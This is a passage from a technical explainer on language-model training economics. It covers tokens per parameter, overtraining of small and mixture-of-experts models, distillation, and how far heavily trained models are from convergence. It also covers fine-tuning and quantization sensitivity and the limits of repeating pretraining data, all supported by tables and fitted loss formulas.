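The developer accepts a higher loss than a larger model could have reached with the same training compute, because the smaller model takes less compute to run. A compute-optimal model with 33.8 billion parameters reaches the smaller model's loss of 2.022 nats with 18% of the training compute. The smaller model takes an extra 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train and saves 5.2 × 10¹⁰ on every token it then processes, so it breaks even after about 11 trillion tokens, or a year of use at 31 billion tokens a day. If few people use the model, or if the developer replaces it within months, the larger model would have used less compute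 in total.

### Tokens per parameter in real models

Sardana and colleagues note that Meta gave lower inference cost as a motive for its first Llama models. They report that the Llama 2 family was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes two other heavily trained models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figure for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) gives the figure for Hugging Face's tiny SmolLM2. The most recent figures are in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models' report on six models released with their training data and code.

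The table covers dense models. It counts only pretraining tokens where developers report a later "mid-training" stage separately.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
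| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | up to 7,300 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2024 | 135 million | 2 trillion | 14,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 850 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 3,160 |
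| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 2026 | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5,810 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 | 0.88 billion | 5.0 trillion | 5,710 |

The K2-Horizon parameter counts exclude the embedding layer and the matching output layer. These layers are large because the models have an unusually large vocabulary, about 250,000 tokens in all but the smallest. Including these layers raises the 7B model to 9.0 billion parameters and lowers its ratio to about 2,440 training tokens per parameter.

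Models in the same family are often trained on the same number of tokens, whatever their size. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for both Llama 3 models, and three of the four dense K2-Horizon models share a training corpus. A developer who optimised the token count separately for each size would rarely get the same number. It seems more likely that developers assemble the largest dataset they consider good enough and use it for most of the family. If so, the smallest models' high ratios of tokens to parameters are partly a by-product of sharing a dataset with larger models.

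Memory is another reason to keep a model small. The 0.9B model is meant for phones, where the hardware limits the number of parameters regardless of what size would be compute-optimal. Once the size is fixed, training on more text is one of the few ways left to lower the loss, and it doesn't increase the compute or memory needed to run the model.

### Active and total parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio depends on whether you count all the parameters or only the active ones, which the model uses for a given token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. In each layer, a small router network picks two of eight alternative blocks, or experts, for every token, so only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters are active at a time.

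Reports from three other developers give all the necessary figures for their models: Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 |
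| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 364 | 36 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 376 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 36.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4,700 | 606 |

Every model in the table was trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter, though the largest ones are close to 20 tokens per total parameter. The active count is the right one for calculating compute, but it exaggerates how near a model is to its limit, because the inactive parameters also help lower the loss.

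K2-Horizon allows a fairly direct comparison, because its sparse 36B-A4B model and its dense 32B model trained on the same data. The sparse model used about a seventh as many parameters per token, yet the dense model had only a modest lead in loss and scored 1.2 to 3.7 points higher on four standard benchmarks. If only active parameters mattered, the Chinchilla formula would give a size term of about 0.21 nats for the sparse model and 0.11 for the dense one, which is a large gap at this scale. The sparse model thus behaved much more like a dense model of its total size than one of its active size. However, the sparse model also has two changes to its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

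Sparsity is therefore an alternative to overtraining a small dense model. A sparse model uses little compute per token without giving up as much capacity, but it takes more memory because the hardware must hold all the experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) adds that sparse models are harder to serve, because different tokens use different experts and the load on the experts can become uneven.

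The two ratios are also growing further apart. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the share of parameters used for each token fell from 9% in GLM-4.5 to 5.4% in GLM-5, both from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Not every developer is cutting active parameters, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Moonshot argues, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, that open-model developers have moved fast on reinforcement learning and inference but barely increased the scale of pretraining, and that this will leave them further behind the best closed models. To match Kimi K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 50 trillion tokens, more than any training set in these tables.

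### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which multiplies the number of tokens per question. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this extra computation recurs with every query, whereas the computation used for training is spread over all of them. In the demand table above, making answers ten times longer could raise use from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. The best model would then shrink from 13.4 billion to 8.7 billion parameters, and its ratio of training tokens to parameters would rise from 193 to 1,140.

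A scaling law can also count the benefit of the extra inference, and not only its cost. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered a model that makes k independent attempts at a problem and succeeds if at least one is right. They added a term for the attempts to the loss formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

G and g are two more fitted constants, and L is now the loss on a particular task. One attempt takes about 2N operations per token, so an inference budget of C_inf allows k = C_inf/(2N) attempts. Substituting this turns the last term into G·(2N/C_inf)^g, which grows with model size. Because larger models get fewer attempts, the optimum moves towards small, heavily overtrained models.

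Roberts and colleagues fitted this law, and a second one that models accuracy directly, to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They then compared real models under equal budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best model from the ordinary compute-optimal range, which had 455 million parameters. The budgets imply that the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts, while the large one was trained on 21 tokens per parameter and had two attempts. The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, though both success rates were below 2% on some of them.

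The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks, but the best ratio became somewhat less extreme. Roberts and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

Making many attempts is useful mainly when something can pick out the correct one, such as a test suite for a program. It also differs from producing one long chain of reasoning. The experiments support overtraining in this setting, but none of the models had more than a billion parameters, so the results don't establish the best ratio for a large reasoning model.

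There is also evidence that small models cannot make up for everything by thinking longer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* tested five reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. All five became less accurate as problems grew, and the models with more parameters could handle larger problems. DeepSeek found a similar limit when it compared its two V4 models, Flash and Pro. Flash has about a quarter of Pro's active parameters, so it can write almost four times as many tokens for the same compute. With a larger thinking budget, Flash came close to Pro on reasoning tasks but remained behind on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

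Long contexts also weaken the incentive to choose small models. Like 6ND for training, the 2N estimate leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate as 2 × layers × attention width × context length. For K2-Horizon 7B, this attention computation equals 2N at a context of about 47,000 tokens. K2-Horizon 32B has 4.6 times as many parameters as the 7B model but needs only 3.6 times as much attention computation, so choosing the smaller model saves a smaller proportion of the compute when contexts are long.

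Architecture can change the compute needed to run a model without changing the number of parameters. With a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, although it has more active parameters. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work on response times that also found that parameter count doesn't fully predict efficiency.

### Distillation from larger models

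Distillation trains a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token, not only on the token that came next in the text. In the A-and-B source from earlier, ordinary text shows only which letter followed a particular A. A perfect teacher would give the student the probability of 0.2, so the student would not have to estimate it from many examples.

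*Large language models and the entropy of English* describes how Meta used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets in pretraining Llama 3.2 1B. Richer targets should let a student of a given size approach its limit with fewer tokens, which would lower the ratio of tokens to parameters. They also require more computation per token, unless the developer has already stored the teacher's outputs. Training the student takes about 7 billion operations per token, while one prediction from the 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 140 billion.

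But distillation also makes very small models good enough to deploy, and having fewer parameters raises the ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 7,300 tokens per parameter, so the richer targets from distillation didn't lead it to stop near the compute-optimal point.

Distillation does not remove the size term, since the student still has to fit what it learns into its own parameters. A student trained only on a teacher's probabilities minimizes its training loss by matching the teacher, so even with unlimited capacity and text it would still have the teacher's excess loss.

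Developers also use distillation after pretraining. DeepSeek trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them as teachers for a single V4 model, and NVIDIA did something similar with Nemotron 3 Ultra. These stages don't affect the pretraining ratios in the tables, but synthetic text in the pretraining data does. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, which gave the developers a larger dataset and made high ratios easier to reach.

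### What closed models leave out

Calculating a model's tokens per parameter requires its training token count and its parameter count, and developers of closed models usually keep at least one of these private. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, Amazon had not published the parameter counts, number of layers or internal width of its Nova models by March 2026, which the page calls typical of closed commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* credits Amazon with describing how it acquires training data (licensing, web crawling, synthetic generation and human annotation), but a token count can't be calculated from a list of methods.

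An outside estimate of training compute would not determine the ratio of tokens to parameters either, because it gives only their product. A run of 10²⁵ operations could train a dense model with 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20 to 1, or one with 50 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 670 to 1. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an excess loss of about 0.095 nats for the larger model and about 0.115 for the smaller one.

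## Does a heavily overtrained model stop improving?

In the Chinchilla formula, more training text always lowers the predicted loss, though by less and less. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, and many small models now train on thousands. In two 2024 studies, researchers trained models well beyond the fitted range to see whether the loss keeps falling.

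### Loss at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of six sizes on web text and code, without repeating any data. The longest run at each size was as follows.

| Parameters | Highest tokens per parameter | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 10,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 367 million | 1,000 | 367 billion |
| 749 million | 500 | 375 billion |
| 1.26 billion | 250 | 315 billion |
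| 2.46 billion | 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6.05 billion | 20 | 121 billion |

The loss did not level off at any model size. Average scores on a large set of benchmarks also kept rising, and a small reduction in loss raised accuracy more when the loss was already low. There is little evidence about extreme ratios, however, because only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter and the largest was not overtrained at all.

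A loss can be close to its limit and still be falling. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, a model with 151 million parameters has a data term of 0.17 nats at 1,000 tokens per parameter and 0.07 at 10,000. Its size term is 0.69 nats in both cases. Training on ten times as much text therefore lowers the loss by only 0.10 nats, to about 3% above the lowest loss the model's size allows.

For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out de Vries's 2023 suggestion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model, whatever its training data. Sardana and colleagues tested this and found no support for it, because they saw no plateau. But a minimum size doesn't require a plateau, since the Chinchilla formula has none and still implies the 10.7-billion-parameter minimum for matching Chinchilla, about 15% of Chinchilla's size.

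Including the long runs also changed the estimated entropy floor, E. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, E was 0.17 nats, but when they used all 47 runs, it was 1.45 nats. None of their fits described the smallest model's longest runs well, so the formula may be too simple for runs that long.

### Can small runs predict the loss of an overtrained model?

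Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets. The ratios ran from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M, assuming that the exponents for size and data are equal:

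L(C, M) = E + (p·M^h + q·M^(−h)) / C^h

Here p, q and h are fitted constants, and h is half the shared exponent. If M stays fixed while the model and its dataset grow together, the excess loss shrinks at the same rate whether M is 20 or 640. Overtraining only increases the excess loss by a constant factor. The measured losses followed this pattern closely.

If a single model instead trains for longer, its M grows in proportion to C. The first term in the bracket, divided by C^h, is then a constant, which is the size term again.

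Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss, although the five runs together used 300 times less compute than the large one. On a loss of 2.5 nats, 0.7% is about 0.018 nats. An error of that size is small enough for planning a run, but it is a fifth of the 0.09 nats that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for the model's data term.

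Benchmark scores were harder to predict. For the same model, the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was off by 3.6%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse, with one off by 82% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss predictions were also unreliable at 5 tokens per parameter, and they often failed on code when the models had trained on filtered English web pages.

### What developers have reported

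Meta's reports describe similar behaviour in larger models. *LLaMA* (2023) gives "a constant improvement in performance as we were scaling" as a reason to train larger models on more text. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that after 2 trillion tokens, its models "still did not show any sign of saturation".

The Llama 2 models all trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, but their final losses were far apart. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives the losses, read from Meta's chart, as 1.75 nats for the 7B model, 1.675 for 13B, 1.575 for 34B and 1.5 for 70B. The 7B model had ten times as many tokens per parameter as the 70B model and still finished 0.25 nats higher. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a gap of only 0.10 nats, so for Meta's models and data, size seems to have mattered more than the formula suggests.

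Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, tried to find the limit of a model with 36 million parameters. With about four times the training compute, it matched a 170-million-parameter model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, and it still had room to improve. A power law, which has a long tail of small gains, fitted its losses better than an exponential curve, which approaches its limit quickly.

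### Why a flat curve may not have converged

A loss curve can flatten because the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, is too high for the parameters to settle. The training program estimates the best direction for each adjustment from a small sample of text, so every adjustment is partly random.

Suppose the loss rises steeply in one direction, as ½kx², where x is the distance from the lowest point. If the random part of each gradient has variance s² and the learning rate η is small, x keeps fluctuating around zero, and the loss stays on average about ηs²/4 above its minimum. Training for more steps at the same learning rate doesn't reduce this extra loss, but halving the learning rate halves it.

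Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss to a river valley. The parameters bounce between steep hillsides while slowly moving downstream. A high learning rate causes bigger bounces but faster progress downstream. Lowering the rate lets the parameters settle near the river, and the loss drops because the bouncing no longer hides that progress.

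They tested this picture by blending the parameters of two checkpoints (saved copies of a model) in varying proportions. When both checkpoints came from the period with a constant learning rate, the loss was lowest at intermediate blends, as it would be between opposite hillsides. When both came from the period when the learning rate was falling, the loss declined steadily from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the parameters changed a lot during the constant period while the loss barely moved, then changed less as the learning rate fell and the loss dropped quickly.

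Developers mainly use two schedules for lowering the learning rate. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run, following half a cosine wave. Hu and colleagues confirmed, at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, that this schedule works best when it ends at the same time as the run, so the developer must choose the length of the run in advance.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it quickly in a final decay phase. The loss is higher than with a cosine schedule for most of training, but the decay brings it down to the same level or lower. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the decay and continue training at the high learning rate.

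Studies differ on how long the final phase should last. Hu and colleagues found that 10% of the tokens was enough and 2.5% too little. In *IMU-1* (2026), a final phase of 20% matched the cosine schedule's loss of 3.125 nats. A final phase of 10% gave 3.234, worse than the 3.188 reached with no decay. That odd ordering suggests noise affected the comparison.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with and without learning-rate decay. Without decay, the 1-billion-parameter model finished 0.071 nats above the best run with decay, and the 8-billion-parameter model finished 0.127 nats above. For comparison, Chinchilla's estimated data term is 0.075 nats. A loss curve that is nearly flat at a constant learning rate can therefore be as far from its limit as a compute-optimal model is when it stops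 training.

Even after very long training, the loss can still fall when the learning rate is lowered. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed the checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. The model trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and its loss on held-out text then fell consistently as the learning rate came down.

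Part of a late drop in loss can come from a change in the training data. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes training a small model for European languages, with the share of high-quality text raised to 30% in the last tenth of training. The paper attributes the sharp fall in loss at that point to the new mixture. Changing the mixture also changes the entropy floor, so this kind of drop doesn't show how much closer the model has come to the floor.

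### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

A base model's loss doesn't show how well the model will respond to further training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as example conversations, and can make a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B on the same set of conversations. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but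 that is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

Springer and colleagues proposed that pretraining makes a model progressively more sensitive to changes in its parameters. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained longer. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of extra pretraining, so the loss after adding noise began to rise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

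They also analysed a simple two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If the network has width d and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)·σ

This becomes positive once σ is below 2dγ². From then on, each new feature improves the undisturbed network but makes the disturbed one worse.

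The OLMo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens. Springer and colleagues note that the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower learning rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the learning rate is the main cause. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when its parameters were slightly and randomly altered. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. The amount SmolLM3 forgot when fine-tuned also rose suddenly for checkpoints from the same point in pretraining onward.

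The number of tokens may still matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small runs, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But a longer cosine run also takes more steps at low learning rates, so this result doesn't settle whether the number of tokens matters. Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and most of their models had between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

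Experiments by Yano and colleagues support the learning-rate explanation. Their models trained without learning-rate decay had a higher loss after pretraining, but after fine-tuning they scored higher than the best models with decay, by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. The advantage also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

Other groups have reproduced the decline only in part, or found ways to reduce it:

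- *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the conversations that Springer and colleagues had used. With longer pretraining, the loss on similar conversations kept falling, while the loss on a different set levelled off or rose slightly. As chat models, the later checkpoints were about equal.
- *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduced the decline with ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in some pretraining text, or switching gradually from one kind of training to the other, reduced it.
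- *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed pretraining instead, in over 80 runs. One method, which steers training towards less sensitive parameters, cut forgetting by 80% in a test on code. The benefit grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

Together, these results suggest that the problem is more likely a side effect of particular training methods than a fixed limit on how long pretraining can usefully continue.

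### Rounding the parameters

Developers often round a model's parameters after training, for example from 16 bits each to 4, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. This rounding, called quantization, is another disturbance that overtrained models can be sensitive to.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, pretrained 465 models. For the rounding experiments, they used models with 30 million to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, which gave ratios of up to nearly 1,000. The loss added by rounding to P bits fitted

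δ = K · (D^r / N^s) · e^(−P/t)

where K, r, s and t are fitted constants. Since r and s came out similar, the added loss depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. More training text lowers the data term B/D^b but raises δ. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the point where extra text starts to make the rounded model worse:

r·δ = b·B/D^b

Coarser rounding makes δ larger, so the model reaches this point after training on less text. Kumar and colleagues saw this rise in loss in their most overtrained models.

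Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the learning rate explains much of this effect too. They rounded hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens, then jumped as the learning rate fell.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate at several points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens. The damage from rounding was similar each time. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiments with the original cosine schedule, the damage grew with the amount of text. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed stable in the 160-million one. Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints reduced the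 damage further. Kumar and colleagues' formula therefore seems to describe one way of training, and the harm it predicts from extra data may not occur with others.

### How close do the longest runs come to convergence?

Qwen3-8B is one of the most heavily trained models of its size, with 36 trillion training tokens for 8.2 billion parameters. No published formula was fitted to its data, but two formulas fitted to other models give a rough idea of where it is on its loss curve.

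| Coefficients | Size term | Data term | Distance above converged loss | Gain from doubling the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.17 | 0.023 | 1.2% | 0.005 nats |
| Sardana and colleagues, all 47 runs | 0.55 | 0.08 | 4% | 0.012 nats |

The two fits differ by a factor of three in their estimates of excess loss, but in both, the model's size accounts for about 88% of it. The longest runs therefore approach convergence only in the weaker sense of coming within a few percent of the lowest loss their architecture and size allow. More text of the same kind would bring Qwen3-8B slightly closer to that limit, but the limit is 0.17 to 0.55 nats above the entropy floor.

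## Why is most data seen only once, and how often can it be repeated?

To double the training text of Qwen3-8B, its developers would need either another 36 trillion tokens or a second pass over the existing ones. Both options take the same compute, but new text is usually better while it is available and suitable.

In the A-and-B example from the first section, more passes over the same fifty As could not improve the estimate of how often a B follows an A, but fifty new As would cut its standard error from 0.057 to 0.040. Real models do learn something from a second pass, because they don't extract everything from the text in the first. Repeated text reduces only optimisation error, while new text also reduces estimation error.

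### Which sources developers repeat

Language models are trained on their data roughly once on average, but the number of passes differs greatly between sources. The next table shows how many times GPT-3 and Olmo 3 were trained on each part of their data. The GPT-3 figures come from OpenAI's 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The Olmo 3 figures are the tokens used in pretraining divided by the tokens available, both as given in the Allen Institute's 2025 report.

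| Model | Source | Tokens available | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Filtered web crawl | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| GPT-3 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| GPT-3 | Books, first collection | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 | Books, second collection | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Web crawl | 8.1 trillion | 0.55 |
| Olmo 3 | Scientific and other PDFs | 972 billion | 0.83 |
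| Olmo 3 | Code | 137 billion | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3 | arXiv papers | 21 billion | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.68 |

Both developers left about half of their web crawl unused while repeating smaller sources several times. They evidently judged that a third pass over good text was worth more than a first pass over the leftover web pages. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trend: developers filter web text aggressively and then repeat the best subsets. A fresh token is therefore worth more than a repeated one only if the two are of similar quality.

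### The four-pass rule

Most advice on repetition goes back to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying the compute budget and the number of passes. At a given budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on all-new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary of the study that smaller gains continued to roughly 16 passes and ended at about 40.

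Muennighoff and colleagues expressed this as a discount on repeated tokens. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model sees it R more times after the first pass, the repeated text is worth as much as this many fresh tokens:

D_eff = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

D_eff then replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The constant R* controls how quickly repetition loses its value, and the study's estimate of it was about 15.4.

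For four passes, R is 3. The exponential is e^(−0.195) = 0.823, so D_eff = U · (1 + 15.39 × 0.177) = 3.73U. Four passes therefore give 93% as much effective data as one pass over four times as much unique text. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, this makes the data term only 2.6% larger.

For 40 passes, R is 39, the exponential is 0.079 and D_eff is 15.2U. About 15 passes' worth of fresh text would have trained the model equally well, so more than 60% of the computation was wasted. The fortieth pass adds 8% as much as the same amount of fresh text would. However long training continues, D_eff can't exceed 16.4U.

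### When repetition raises the loss

D_eff never decreases, so the formula implies that another pass may not help but never does harm. Later experiments contradict this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, and its loss on unseen text fell at first and then rose as they added passes. They point out that the 2023 study acknowledged this problem and, before fitting its formula, excluded most of the runs that overfitted. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, saw the same rise when they repeated 4 million tokens of specialised text too many times.

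Lovelace and colleagues measured how much repeating data hurts a model. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-pass runs alone, then used it to predict the loss of the multi-pass runs as if every repeated token were new. They took the amount by which the actual loss exceeded this prediction as the harm from repetition.

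This cost grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats. It was also higher for larger models and smaller datasets, which fits the idea that a model with more spare capacity memorises its text sooner. Their formula keeps the full benefit of every token and adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·(1 + R))^b + P · R^d · (N/U^g)^k

P, d, g and k are fitted constants. For the web text, d was 1.68, so doubling the number of repeats roughly triples the penalty.

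The table compares the two formulas for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. It uses the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their own runs, including a new R* of 7.75 for the older formula.

| Passes | Same amount of fresh text | Discount formula (2023) | Penalty formula (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
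| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The formulas differ by a few hundredths of a nat up to eight passes. At eight, the penalty is 0.135 nats and the loss is close to its lowest point. By 16 passes, the penalty has grown to 0.48 nats and outweighs the benefit of further training. The older formula still predicts an improvement at that point. Across all the multi-pass runs, the older formula explained 58% of the variation in loss and the new one explained over 99%.

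The exact shape of the penalty is less certain than that comparison suggests. Lovelace and colleagues also refitted their formula to the 2023 study's runs, which went up to 64 passes. It again outperformed the older formula, but d came out at 1.04, which means the damage in those runs was nearly proportional to the number of repeats.

The choice of formula matters when a developer has too little text for its compute. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the older formula gives a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the text, while the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one's final loss was 0.09 nats lower.

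Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this advice to the base formula's coefficients, which came from DeepMind's runs and fit the 2023 study's own single-pass runs poorly. Refitting the coefficients to those single-pass runs makes the older formula favour larger models and fewer passes too.

The four-pass rule still stands for models of ordinary proportions. A simpler version of the penalty is 0.023 × R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Three repeats would raise the loss by 0.07 nats for a model with one unique token per parameter, but by only 0.003 for a model with 20. The heavily overtrained models described earlier have hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, so a few repeats should raise their loss even less. This is an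 extrapolation, though, because the experiments stopped at about a billion parameters.

### Why the best number of passes varies

If R* is fixed, a small dataset and a large one tolerate the same number of passes. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They used linear regression, a setting simple enough to solve, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features and the data contain random noise with variance σ². They asked how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match K passes over n examples.

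They found two regimes. When K is much smaller than log n, K passes are worth almost exactly K times as much data. When K is much larger than log n, the excess error settles at

σ²d / (2n)

After enough passes over a sample of n examples, the error no longer depends on the number of passes, because repeated training has removed the optimisation error and left only the estimation error.

Larger datasets can be repeated more times before the benefit runs out, because the boundary between the regimes rises with log n, where n is the dataset size. The boundary rises faster, as a power of n, in a version of the problem with a few common features and many rare ones, as in language. Yan and colleagues also trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens, and the useful number of passes again grew with log n.

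The theorem assumes a constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls in the right way, a single pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so later passes can reduce the error less. Most real pretraining lowers the learning rate, so the logarithm may not apply exactly.

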